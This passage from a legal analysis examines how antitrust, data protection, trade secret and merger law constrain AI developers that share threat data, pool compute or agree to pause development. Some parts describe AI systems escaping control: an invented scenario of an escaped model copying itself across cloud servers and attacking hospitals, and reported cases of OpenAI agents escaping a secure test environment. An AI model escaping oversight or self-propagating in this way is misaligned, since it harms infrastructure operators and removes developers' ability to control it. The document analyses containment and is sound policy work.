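The best-documented example of legal caution concerns distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. Early in 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that Chinese companies had been distilling their models on an industrial scale. Each developer sees only the accounts that query its own model, so the evidence is scattered. Analysts at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, have suggested that developers share account details, network addresses, patterns of behaviour and scrambled versions of the prompts.

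According to Just Security, Meserole testified that the Forum's members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation. They had not discussed how to counter it. In his written testimony, he asked for clear guidance on what security information companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and said in a footnote that guidance on distillation would be especially valuable.

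The members had some legal reason to distinguish identifying distillation from countering it. Detection needs only technical data, but countermeasures soon raise the question of which customers to refuse, and a joint decision on that is a group boycott. Those customers also make rival models, so the companies would be in much the same position as the dressmakers who boycotted the sellers of copies. The 2015 Act may not help them, since it excludes conduct that solely violates consumer terms of service. Distillers who use false identities have arguably done more than that, and large business accounts may not count as "consumer" accounts, but a cautious lawyer would hesitate to rely on either argument.

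A rogue system raises an easier legal question than distillation, because A's escaped model is nobody's competitor and the recipients of a warning can act on it separately. The testimony is therefore better evidence of how company lawyers react to legal doubt than of what the law forbids in an emergency. Just Security describes similar caution inside companies, where lawyers are uncomfortable letting researchers call their counterparts at a rival directly. Its account rests partly on off-the-record remarks by employees, and it acknowledges that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation.

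Official guidance could remove some of this doubt. In April 2026 the Trump administration promised to help companies coordinate against distillation, but the agencies have not yet issued an AI security counterpart to the 2014 statement. In the meantime a company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter or the FTC for an advisory opinion, but an answer often takes months.

### Privacy, trade secrets and contracts

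Even where antitrust law allows rivals to share data, the data may belong to somebody else. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts what companies that carry or store communications for the public may disclose. D and E plainly fall under it, but it is less certain whether a chatbot developer does.

Under the 1986 Act, D may give a private company such as A records about an account, including login times and network addresses, but generally not the contents of its files or messages. D can disclose the contents if the customer consents, as the real owner of a stolen account probably would, or if disclosure is necessary to protect D's own rights or property. But if the model opened an account under an invented name, D has nobody to ask for consent, and D's own property may not be at risk if the model attacks only other companies.

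An emergency exception allows D to give a government body the relevant contents and records, without a warrant or court order, if D believes in good faith that danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. A model that has shut down a hospital's computers could meet that standard, but one that only steals computing time would not. The exception does not allow D to send the same contents to B. For that, D would need the 2015 Act, which lets it share a threat indicator despite any other law, provided that the contents are necessary to describe or identify the threat. The copy's own code and instructions might qualify, but an innocent customer's correspondence on the same server would not.

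No American statute can excuse D from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies to the servers in Germany. Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal ground before it shares personal data, and network addresses can be personal data. The most useful ground is "legitimate interests", which the regulation's preamble extends to network security as long as the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate. D can decide for itself, without a permit, whether this ground applies, but it must weigh its reasons for sharing the data against the interests of the people concerned and be ready to justify its decision later.

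The GDPR also has an emergency ground, which allows a company to process personal data to protect somebody's vital interests, broadly their life or physical safety. Under the preamble, this ground is mainly for cases where no other clearly fits, so D would normally rely on network security first. Sending the data from Germany to A in the United States requires a further justification under the rules on transfers. Those rules have exceptions for important reasons of public interest and for vital interests, but the second applies only when the person whose data is sent is unable to consent. A serious breach of the GDPR can lead to a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

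British law is more permissive here. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a company that processes personal data to respond to an emergency need not balance its interests against the individual's. The emergency must threaten serious damage, for example to human welfare, and the processing must still be necessary.

Trade secret law has no emergency exception that lets a company give another company's secrets to a rival. American law does protect an individual who reveals a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An engineer at D could use that protection to alert the FBI, but not to alert B. A can share its own secrets with anyone under a confidentiality agreement. Without one, A risks losing legal protection for them, because the law protects only secrets that a company takes reasonable steps to keep. A customer's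 source code or product plans in the logs are a harder problem, because A has no right to give them away.

A customer contract has no emergency exception unless the parties wrote one into it. Many confidentiality clauses allow disclosures that the law requires, but a voluntary warning to a competitor is not one of those. The 2015 Act is ambiguous here, because it bars lawsuits over properly shared indicators but also provides that nothing in it supersedes a contract or abolishes a trade secret. If D shared an indicator in breach of a promise to a customer, D would rely on the first provision and the customer on the second. D can avoid this dispute by adding a sentence to its standard terms now that allows it to share technical evidence of an attack with other affected companies.

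## Can rivals lend each other compute, models and staff?

US antitrust law would probably allow competing developers to pool chips, models and engineers for a few weeks to fight a rogue system. Their legal risk would be higher if the pool had no end date, or if they used it to agree on how they compete elsewhere. They would have little official guidance, because the antitrust agencies withdrew the relevant guidelines in December 2024 and the main statute on joint research covers only part of an emergency team's work.

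AI companies already share computing power for commercial reasons. PYMNTS's *Competitor Collaborations In the Age of AI* (2026) lists compute-pooling among the arrangements that high costs are encouraging, and access to scarce computing resources among the benefits. In the invented case, C would lend idle chips, B would lend its intrusion-tracing model, and all three developers would lend some of their engineers.

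### How a court would judge a temporary pool

A court would first ask whether the companies were working on a genuine joint project. The Federal Trade Commission and U.S. Department of Justice's *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors* (2000) no longer has official force, but it is still the fullest account of how American enforcers approach that question. The agencies looked for "integration", which usually meant that companies had combined money, technology or other complementary assets to achieve a benefit for consumers that none could achieve alone. When the agencies found integration, they applied the rule of reason to any limits on competition that the joint work reasonably required, much as courts do with ancillary restraints.

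In one example from the guidelines, two of the only three carburettor makers agree that one will supply cars of even-numbered model years and the other cars of odd-numbered years. They save design costs but combine nothing, so the agreement is illegal per se. In another example, two software companies with different design skills build a better word processor together, which counts as integration. A's emergency team resembles the software companies' project. If B and C instead agreed that B would work only on cyberattacks and C only on biological risks, their agreement would be more like the carburettor makers'.

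Companies that integrate their operations get a full review of the effects on competition, but a court can still find their arrangement unlawful. In 2006 the Supreme Court refused to condemn per se a joint venture in which Texaco and Shell had combined their western US refining and petrol businesses and charged one price for both brands. In 2024 an appeal court upheld a ruling that an alliance between American Airlines and JetBlue, which had pooled airport slots and shared revenue on flights from New York and Boston, was unlawful under the rule of reason. The U.S. Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission cited both decisions in *Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission Withdraw Guidelines for Collaboration Among Competitors* (2024), in which they told companies to consult the statutes and case law instead of the withdrawn guidelines.

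The next issue is what each company gives up. Under the 2000 guidelines, the agencies worried when partners had to contribute specialised assets they could not easily replace, because a company without those assets cannot compete even if it is free to do so. Suppose C lends 10,000 idle chips for two weeks. The loan amounts to 3.36 million chip-hours, worth about $10 million at an assumed $3 an hour, and does not affect C's own products. If C lent most of its chips and had to postpone its next model, it would become a weaker competitor to A and B.

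A pool also reveals commercial secrets. C can see how much computing power the team uses. B can read every question A's engineers ask the tracing model if B hosts it on its own servers. The guidelines suggested keeping marketing staff out of a joint research project and having an independent third party handle sensitive information. In an emergency, B could store the team's queries where its product staff cannot reach them, and an outside security firm could allocate C's chips so that A and B never learn C's training schedule.

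B may also worry that A could distil the borrowed model. A's promise not to do so would very probably count as ancillary, like B's promise not to exploit what it learns from A's logs. Lending a model to people abroad, or to foreign engineers in the United States, may also require an export licence.

Lending staff raises a less obvious difficulty. B will not want A to hire away the engineers it has lent, but a bare agreement between employers not to recruit each other's workers can be a crime. In 2021 an appeal court considered a similar arrangement between two rival agencies that supplied travelling nurses to hospitals. One agency filled some of its vacancies with the other's nurses, on condition that the other did not poach the first agency's staff. The court held that the condition was ancillary to the collaboration and applied the rule of reason. In 2023 another appeal court refused to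 assume that a no-poaching clause was ancillary merely because it was in a McDonald's franchise contract. A's team should therefore limit any such promise to the engineers on loan and to a short period.

Under the guidelines, as under *Alston*, a slightly narrower alternative was not enough to condemn an agreement. The agencies asked only whether a practical and significantly less restrictive arrangement was available when the parties made their agreement.

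Such leniency would not last, because the agencies judged a collaboration by its effects at the time of the possible harm. In one of their examples, 25 small banks set up a cash-machine network and promise not to join any other. Ten years later the network has 900 banks and 60% of the machines in its area, and the promise may have become unlawful. An emergency team could run into the same problem if A, B and C kept sharing chips for convenience after they had removed the last rogue copy. They should write an end date into the first agreement.

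### Who may join

The 2000 guidelines do not cover how a collaboration affects rivals outside it, though the agencies warned in them that they might still take action over such effects. The main precedent on this question is *Associated Press v. United States* (1945). The Associated Press was a cooperative of more than 1,200 newspapers that shared the news they gathered. Its by-laws barred members from passing that news to non-members and let a member make it harder for a local competitor to join. The competitor could then need a majority vote and have to pay a sum that exceeded $1 million in New York.

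The Supreme Court held that these by-laws violated the Sherman Act, though it did not object to newspapers gathering news together. The by-laws were unlawful even though other news agencies existed and a newspaper could survive without the Associated Press. The court order let the cooperative keep choosing its members, as long as it ignored how a new member would affect the business of existing ones.

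A small developer, F, might ask to join A's team because rogue copies are attacking F's customers too. If the team has built the only good detector and keeps it for members, F's customers have a reason to move to A, B or C. The team could turn F away if F could not protect A's model weights from theft. It would be in serious trouble if an email showed that it had turned F away for undercutting C's prices. The safest course is to offer the detector to every affected company on reasonable terms, and to share the weights and details of unpatched vulnerabilities only with a smaller group chosen on security grounds.

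A single company that chooses its own partners, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, faces far less risk. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to sell the model to the general public, because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead, it gave selected partners access for defensive work under the name Project Glasswing. The partners included Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which develop AI models themselves, as well as Apple, Nvidia, the security firm CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and offered up to $100 million in usage credits.

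The programme is good evidence that a developer can give a competitor access to a powerful, restricted model for defensive work without a new statute. It is weaker evidence about a pool, because Anthropic acted as a supplier, and American law generally lets a single company decide whom to deal with unless it is abusing a monopoly. The partners could use the model through hosted services, so Anthropic did not have to hand over the weights. OpenAI was not among the named partners. If Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had jointly decided to exclude it, their lawyers would have had to consider Associated Press v. United States (1945), in which the Supreme Court ruled against a news cooperative whose rules made it harder for members' competitors to join.

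### How far above the old 20% line?

The 20% threshold in the 2000 guidelines, which the agencies called a "safety zone", applied to every market that a collaboration might affect. The agencies added together the joint venture's share and the entire market share of every participant, because companies that work together on one thing may start to compete less elsewhere. In the guidelines' example, three companies with 6% each and a joint venture with 3% have a combined share of 21%, just outside the safety zone.

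Three leading AI developers would be far from the line. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a report from a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimates that of the money companies spend on access to language models through an API (the interface by which one program calls another), Anthropic receives 55%, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. The Chinese journalist 岳 (2026) sets out these figures in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports a survey by the news site VentureBeat of which company's platform 162 businesses mainly used in August to run AI agents.

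| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business spending on model access (Menlo Ventures) | 55% | 31% | 9% | 95% |
| Main platform for AI agents (Marshall) | 11% | 33% | 24% | 68% |

The two sources differ on which company leads, but the three together hold more than three times the old limit by either measure. On the spending figures, Anthropic and OpenAI each exceed 20% alone, so no pool containing either could have qualified. The small companies that would fit inside the zone are the least likely to have spare chips or a model strong enough to help.

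A share of 95% does not make the pool illegal. The agencies stressed that many collaborations outside the zone were harmless or good for competition, and that they would judge them on ordinary factors such as how long the arrangement lasts and what the partners remain free to do. The zone also gave no protection to agreements that are illegal per se, and the U.S. Department of Justice explains in a paper that even conduct within such a zone "may still be challenged". High shares mainly mean that the companies would have to justify the pool with evidence, and that a plaintiff could more easily show that they had the power to harm customers.

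The 20% test also depends on which market a court examines. There may be no market yet for a service that finds escaped models across several clouds. If the pool sells nothing, has no role in its members' pricing and ends in a month, a plaintiff would struggle to show that it affected the market for language models. The 95% figure would matter most if the members also agreed to withdraw products.

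A second safety zone covered joint research. The agencies would not normally object on innovation grounds if at least three other independent groups had the assets and the incentive to do closely comparable research. Felstead doubts that either zone would help frontier developers, and he is right about the 20% zone. The research zone is more promising. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google pooled their work on detecting rogue systems, Meta, SpaceXAI, Microsoft and Chinese developers would remain outside. According to 岳, Chinese developers receive 89% of American companies' spending on open models. The companies would still have to show that three of these outsiders had the assets and the incentive to do comparable work on detection, and the zone would cover only the research.

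Neither zone is currently in force. In July 2024 Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* urged the agencies to make clear that cooperation on AI safety was allowed and even expected. Five months later the agencies withdrew their general guidance, saying it risked "creating safe harbors that have no basis in federal antitrust statutes" and ignored AI and other fast-changing technologies. But a footnote to the withdrawal confirmed that their 2014 statement on sharing data about cyber threats still stands, and that statement matters to A's team.

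Other groups besides ICLE want much of the old text back. In its *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), ITIF, a think tank that generally defends collaborations, asks for the 20% zone and suggests presuming research ventures lawful if they stop short of a monopoly or duopoly. *AAI Comments on Revised Competitor Collaboration Guidelines* (2026), from the American Antitrust Institute, which favours vigorous enforcement, urges the agencies to keep the key themes of the 2000 guidelines. The agencies were still working on a replacement in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that a senior American official wants to hear more about possible AI safety collaborations before deciding whether they are a problem.

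### The cooperative research statute

In 1984, Congress passed a statute giving joint research some protection that does not depend on the agencies' guidelines. The *National Cooperative Production Amendments of 1993* extended that protection to joint production, and the combined law is called the *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993*.

It defines a joint venture broadly, as any group of activities by two or more parties for purposes such as systematic study, testing, the exchange and analysis of research information, or the production of a product or service. The parties need not set up a company. If engineers from A, B and C examined together how the escaped model hides in a server, their work would easily meet the definition.

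When parties make or perform a contract to carry out such a venture, courts must judge that conduct by the rule of reason instead of treating it as illegal per se, under both federal and state antitrust law. This protection is automatic. Felstead points out that it covers only contracts, while the definition of a venture is broader, so a team that forms by telephone would be wise to sign at least a one-page contract.

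Members of the venture can also limit their liability to actual damages, interest and legal costs if one of them notifies the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing a written agreement. The notification must give the members' names and the venture's nature and objectives. If the venture will produce something, it must also give the nationality of the members and of whoever controls them. One of the agencies must publish a short notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, within 30 days. The limit applies to claims filed from the date of publication, or after 30 days if the agencies miss the deadline, and covers only conduct described in the notification.

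Suppose F proves that its unlawful exclusion from the team cost it $4 million. A, B and C would owe $12 million plus F's legal costs without a notification, or $4 million plus interest and those costs with one. The lower amount applies only if F sues after the notification takes effect, so a notification sent on Monday can reduce the damages for something the team did on Saturday. The venture can recover its own legal costs from a plaintiff whose claim was frivolous or in bad faith.

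The filing deadline is therefore a smaller obstacle than it seems. The Act fits an emergency badly mainly because it excludes agreements that restrict what members produce or sell outside the venture, along with market division and unnecessary exchanges of prices or costs. A joint two-week suspension of coding assistants would fall outside the Act, so the possible award in the earlier example would remain $90 million. A joint decision by D and E to refuse certain customers would also fall outside it.

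A further exclusion covers ventures that use existing facilities to produce something, unless the product or technology is new. It does not apply to studying the rogue model on C's chips, because that is research. Running a round-the-clock service that removes copies from customers' servers looks more like production, and C's chips are existing facilities. The companies could argue that nobody has offered such a service before. Even if that argument succeeded, the limit on damages would apply to production only if the main facilities were in the United States, and some of the rogue copies are running on servers in Germany, the United Kingdom and China.

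The Federal Register notice names the members and describes their work in general terms, which is a drawback in this kind of emergency because an escaped model with internet access could read it. The members can withdraw the notification before publication, but then they lose the protection.

The Act would be more useful to developers who prepared early. They could sign a research agreement on detecting and studying rogue systems and file the notification before any emergency, so that a contract is ready if a model escapes. If B or C joined later, the venture would have 90 days to report the change. The developers would still need some other legal basis for suspending products or refusing customers.

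### When lending becomes an acquisition

A loan can also become a transaction that merger law covers. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to notify both agencies before large purchases of shares or assets, and to wait, usually for 30 days, before completing them. In 2026 the basic threshold is $133.9 million. If the agencies ask for more information, known as a second request, the wait continues until 30 days after the companies supply it, and supplying it can take months.

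Renting out chips by the hour is ordinarily a service rather than an acquisition, so C's $10 million loan would require no notice. Letting A use B's model alongside B's other customers is not normally an acquisition either. An exclusive licence to the model can be an acquisition, because it takes an asset away from its owner. A permanent transfer of chips is an acquisition, and would cross the threshold at about 4,500 chips, assuming a price of $30,000 each.

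Hiring can raise the same question. In 2024 Microsoft recruited most of the staff of Inflection, a smaller developer, and paid to license its models. The FTC reportedly looked into whether the companies had arranged the deal to avoid giving notice. Engineers who go back to B after three weeks would not raise that suspicion.

The Act contains no general exception for emergencies, though the agencies can end the waiting period early. In Law360's *Assessing DOJ Antitrust's New, Faster Merger Review Option*, lawyers at Paul Weiss describe a new "targeted" second request as a sign of a friendlier approach to business. Such a request might shorten a long investigation, but it would not help A on a Saturday evening. Companies that start running a business together before the waiting period ends risk a penalty of more than $50,000 a day. In 2025 three oil companies paid $5.6 million because the buyers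 had taken control of the seller's drilling plans too soon.

The agencies could also treat a long-term pool as a merger even if the parties called it a collaboration. Under the 2000 guidelines, they did so when competitors integrated their operations, ended all competition between themselves in a market, and did not set an early enough end date. They generally regarded ten years as long enough to count as permanent, but said the period could vary with the life cycle of the technology. The period would presumably be much shorter for AI models, which developers replace within months. A right to leave was not enough to avoid being treated as a merger. In one example, two oil companies combined their refining for 12 years, and the agencies would probably have treated the deal as a merger even though either company could withdraw on six months' notice.

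OpenAI has made a public promise that could extend to lending a rival compute, models and staff. Its 2018 charter commits it to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned", "safety-conscious" project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, and case-by-case agreements would settle the details. The charter does not explain who would judge whether a project qualifies.

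Felstead considers OpenAI's promise to stop competing separately from its promise to assist the other developer. If OpenAI simply stopped competing, it would be acting alone, and Section 1 of the Sherman Act would not apply. Assisting the other developer requires its consent, so the two would have an agreement under which OpenAI produces less. Felstead thinks this might be an unlawful output restriction, depending on the facts.

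The legal test would depend on the form of the assistance. If OpenAI agreed with Anthropic to stop and provided no real help, a court could treat the agreement as a bare promise not to compete and condemn it per se. If OpenAI moved its chips and researchers into Anthropic's project for good, the deal would look like a merger, and a court would have to examine its effects. That test is more lenient, but the deal would greatly increase market concentration, which merger analysis measures by adding up the squares of the companies' market shares. On Menlo Ventures' spending figures, combining 55% with 31% would raise that total by 2 × 55 × 31, or 3,410 points. Under the agencies' 2023 merger guidelines, an increase of more than 100 points was enough to presume harm if the merged company's share exceeded 30%.

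The charter was written for the final stage of a race to build a more capable system. A's emergency requires much less, since C can lend its chips for three weeks while continuing to compete with A.

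## Can rivals agree to stop development or cut off a system?

Under American antitrust law, a developer can normally halt its own model, and a cloud provider can drop a customer, without anyone's permission. But if rival developers agreed to suspend their models, a court might well hold the agreement illegal per se. It could rule the same way on cloud providers that jointly refused to serve a developer, if they were powerful and competed with it. A binding government order would remove most of the legal risk in both cases.

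### Why a pause resembles a cartel

Courts are hostile to output restrictions because cartels use them to make goods scarce and raise prices. A coordinated pause has the same form, since competitors agree to hold products back.

The comparison is a little less exact if A, B and C halt only the training of new models, because they could go on serving every customer and only quality would suffer. A subscriber who pays $20 a month expects the service to improve, partly because the developer fears losing her to a rival. If the rivals agree to slow down, she pays the same price for a worse service than she would otherwise have had. Courts recognise quality and innovation as forms of competition, but they have seen far fewer agreements to delay research than agreements to close factories. A, B and C could use that inexperience to argue for the rule of reason. That argument would be harder to make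 for an agreement to withdraw a product already on sale.

An agreement to stop together would protect each developer from losing customers to its rivals, which is both why developers would want one and why the law objects to it. Suppose that A, B and C each have 1 million subscribers paying $20 a month. If B alone suspends its coding assistant for two weeks, it refunds $10 million. If a tenth of its customers move to C and stay there for a year, B loses another $24 million. If C stops at the same time, those customers have much less reason to leave. C's promise to stop is therefore worth up to $24 million to B, and without it B might not stop. A plaintiff's lawyer would point to the same $24 million as evidence of the competition that the agreement removed.

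### Four ways to organise a pause

*Coordinated pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, sets out the most developed scheme. As Felstead summarises it, developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model failed, its owner would stop training and deploying it and similar models, and would publish no related research. The other developers would receive notice and pause their own similar models. All of them would then investigate, add safeguards and resume only after the models met set safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett designed the scheme for failed tests, but an escape like that of A's model could also trigger it.

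They described four versions, which differ in what binds the developers, and Felstead estimated the antitrust risk of each.

Under voluntary pausing, the public would press developers to stop, but no promise or law would require them to. Felstead sees little antitrust concern here because the developers have made no agreement.

Under a pausing agreement, the developers sign a contract to have a third party run the tests, to notify each other of failures and to stop certain work until the thresholds are met. Felstead finds "considerable risk" in this version, because the parties agree outright to curtail research and supply.

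In the third version, each developer signs a separate contract with the same outside auditor and promises to pause whenever the auditor reports that any developer's model has failed. The developers make no direct promises to each other, but B's model would still go off the market because A's had failed a test, so Felstead thinks the contracts may work like a joint restraint. He considers this arrangement easier to defend than a direct pact, particularly if the auditor is independent and the tests leave no room for discretion.

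That defence is vulnerable because American courts have long found conspiracies among competitors who dealt only with a common middleman, provided that each knew the others were joining and relied on their doing so. Few developers would sign with the auditor unless their main rivals had signed too, and a plaintiff would point this out. The auditor is more useful for keeping commercial motives out of the decision to stop. It would need authority to decide within hours, since a board that meets monthly would be too slow to help A.

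The last version is a legal requirement to pause. Felstead finds no antitrust violation in obeying one.

### The features that make a pause work also prove it

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking every AI developer to suspend training its most powerful models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no company paused. Felstead argues that this was because no company was confident that its rivals would also pause.

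A company that pauses at a rival's request wants to hear when the others have stopped, verify that they have, and know that any defector will face consequences. Anthropic's conditions for a credible pause, which Felstead discusses in his June 2026 article, include rules for what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. According to Felstead, commitment, notification, verification and consequences for defection also establish the existence and terms of a potentially illegal agreement.

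Giving notice creates a record that the rivals communicated about output. Verification shows that each company expected something of the others, since it would have no reason to inspect a competitor's data centre without a promise to check. Penalties increase the legal risk further, because price-fixing cartels also monitor their members and punish those who cheat. A prosecutor would easily recognise the similarity.

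Developers could adopt some of these features without promising each other anything. B could let outside evaluators into its offices and publish their reports for everyone, including customers, to read. C and the public would both learn that B had stopped, and B would owe C nothing if it started again. This would give C less assurance than a contract. It might be enough for a two-week emergency, when a lapse would soon be visible, but is less likely to be enough for a year-long halt in training.

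B must also word its announcements carefully. Saying that it has suspended a model until it fixes a flaw describes a decision, but saying that it will suspend the model if C does invites C to make a deal. In June 2026, Felstead quoted Anthropic as expecting to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. That is probably lawful as a statement of policy addressed to the world. But the FTC has treated some public remarks as invitations to collude, which it can challenge even if nobody accepts. In 2006 it settled with Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, whose chief executive had used a call with stock analysts to outline how the company and its only rival could end a price war. Private plaintiffs cannot sue under the statute the FTC used.

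### September 2026

The legal argument moved from journals to a courtroom within a week in September 2026, after a summer of public appeals. On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if necessary. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026). On 4 September the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws published a letter calling on the companies to work together to prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026).

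In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face incident had alarmed him. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents, as badly aligned as OpenAI's, could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

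Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, which Anthropic committed to do regardless of what other companies did. Second, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. He wrote that pacing did not mean halting training. He conceded that some useful forms of the second step were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He asked the government to mediate between companies or at least to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Hanley and Rao (2026) called this request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

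The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI supported the Anthropic CEO's call to slow AI development the same day, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026), and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed publicly. Altman said that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). The four companies had endorsed a slower pace in nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

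Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or new legislation before starting work. Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, lends this view some support in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, arguing that existing law leaves more room for collective safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. On 15 September, OpenAI's policy chief disclosed the company's several weeks of safety work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

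On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* seek treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial. They argue that when rivals agree to improve their products more slowly than competition would force them to, subscribers get less for their money.

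The plaintiffs do not dispute that AI is dangerous. Their lead lawyer told AP that it could "kill us all" if private agreements between companies controlled its safety. They object to the agreement between the companies, but not to a company slowing down by itself or asking Congress for regulation or even an exemption. Under the engineers' case, a court that found a bare agreement to restrict output would not have to decide whether the companies' fears were justified.

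As of 5 December 2026, the press has reported no ruling in the case. That is normal after 11 weeks, because defendants usually begin by asking the judge to dismiss a suit, and exchanging written arguments alone takes months. In a related case about Microsoft's cloud deal with OpenAI, a federal judge in California dismissed subscribers' antitrust claim but refused to send the dispute to private arbitration, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*.

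### When do public statements become an agreement?

The defendants' best precedent is *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), another suit by dissatisfied subscribers. They claimed that the regional telephone companies formed in the break-up of AT&T had agreed to stay out of each other's territories and to obstruct newcomers. They had no direct evidence of an agreement, but pointed out that none of the companies had seriously competed in another's territory, and that one chief executive had said publicly that doing so might make a quick dollar but would not be right.

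The Supreme Court dismissed the suit by seven votes to two. Justice David Souter wrote that plaintiffs must allege enough facts to make an agreement plausible, and that parallel behaviour is not enough if it fits independent choice just as well. The telephone companies had an obvious reason to stay in their own territories, since former monopolists tend to want to keep their monopolies. Souter was also concerned about the cost of litigation, because once a judge lets a case proceed, the defendants must hand over documents and testimony, and many will settle even a weak claim to avoid that.

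The *Buist* plaintiffs allege more than a shared habit. They claim that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", with Amodei's essay as the offer, the replies as the acceptance and OpenAI's disclosure of joint work as the confirmation. Their closest precedent is a 1939 case in which a Texas cinema chain sent the same letter to eight film distributors, with all eight names on it, demanding that they set minimum ticket prices at competing cinemas. The distributors went along. The Supreme Court inferred an agreement, without requiring a handshake or a secret meeting, because each distributor knew that the plan needed the others and joined in anyway.

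Their case is weakest on what the companies are supposed to have agreed to. The film distributors had a specific price and list of cities to agree on, whereas the September statements named no date, model or rate of progress. Each company could also have had its own reasons to endorse caution eight weeks after the Hugging Face incident, when opposing it might have made a chief executive look reckless. OpenAI could match Anthropic's evaluators on its own and might regard doing so as good for business. Joint safety work can also speed products up as well as slow them down. The complaint relies on executives' public statements and press reports, without internal documents or confidential witnesses, so the judge will have to decide whether those statements contain a commitment or only an opinion.

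If the case survives, the plaintiffs will face a higher standard. To reach a jury, they will need evidence that tends to exclude the possibility that the companies acted independently. They must also show that models did improve more slowly and what that cost a subscriber, although nobody can observe the models that the companies would otherwise have released.

According to Stan, the plaintiffs use Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies understood their conduct to be coordination, and Altman's decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent. If a developer asks officials whether a joint halt is legal and joins it before getting an answer, its customers could make the same argument against it. Competitors do have a right to ask the government for help together, because the Supreme Court has held since 1961 that joint lobbying does not violate the Sherman Act, even if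 its purpose is to hurt a rival. That should protect the July statement as a petition, but it does not protect whatever the companies do while they wait for an answer.

### Stopping alone, or under a court order

A company that stops development on its own avoids the legal problems of agreeing with rivals to stop. Fortune reported on 26 September that OpenAI's agents had escaped a secure test environment again the previous weekend, and that the company was pausing training for a second time.

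OpenAI had reason to stop regardless of what other developers did, since the agents were its own. B's decision in the invented case is harder. It would be suspending a profitable model over a flaw in A's, with only a suspicion that its own model shares it. Felstead reports Anthropic's argument that a developer pausing alone merely changes who is in front. This is a good objection to a long halt in training but a much weaker one to an emergency suspension, because B would remove one possible source of rogue copies whatever C does.

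On 12 November, nonprofits including the consumer group Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported that the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and on company leaders' own warnings about the danger. Four of the five defendants also face a separate lawsuit that accuses them of agreeing to slow down.

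The suits do not legally conflict. If the nonprofits won, each company would stop because of a court order, which is not a conspiracy. A settlement would be riskier, because if the five defendants negotiated a common slowdown among themselves to end the case, they would have made an agreement. The Supreme Court held in 2013, in a case about delayed generic drugs, that settling a lawsuit does not exempt the terms from antitrust review.

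### Cutting off a rogue developer

So far in the invented case, A has cooperated. Suppose instead that the escaped model belongs to F, the small developer, and that F denies the problem and keeps running the model on servers it rents from D and E. D and E could block the stolen accounts through which the copies spread, and the law is fairly favourable to them if they do only that. But F keeps launching new copies from its own legitimate account, so they might also want to shut F out entirely. An agreement between them to do so would be a group boycott.

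The leading decision on such agreements is *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985). About 100 office-supply shops in the Pacific Northwest owned a cooperative that bought goods in bulk. In 1978 they expelled one member, Pacific, without notice, a hearing or an explanation. Pacific said it was being punished for also selling wholesale. The cooperative said Pacific had broken a rule by failing to report a change of ownership.

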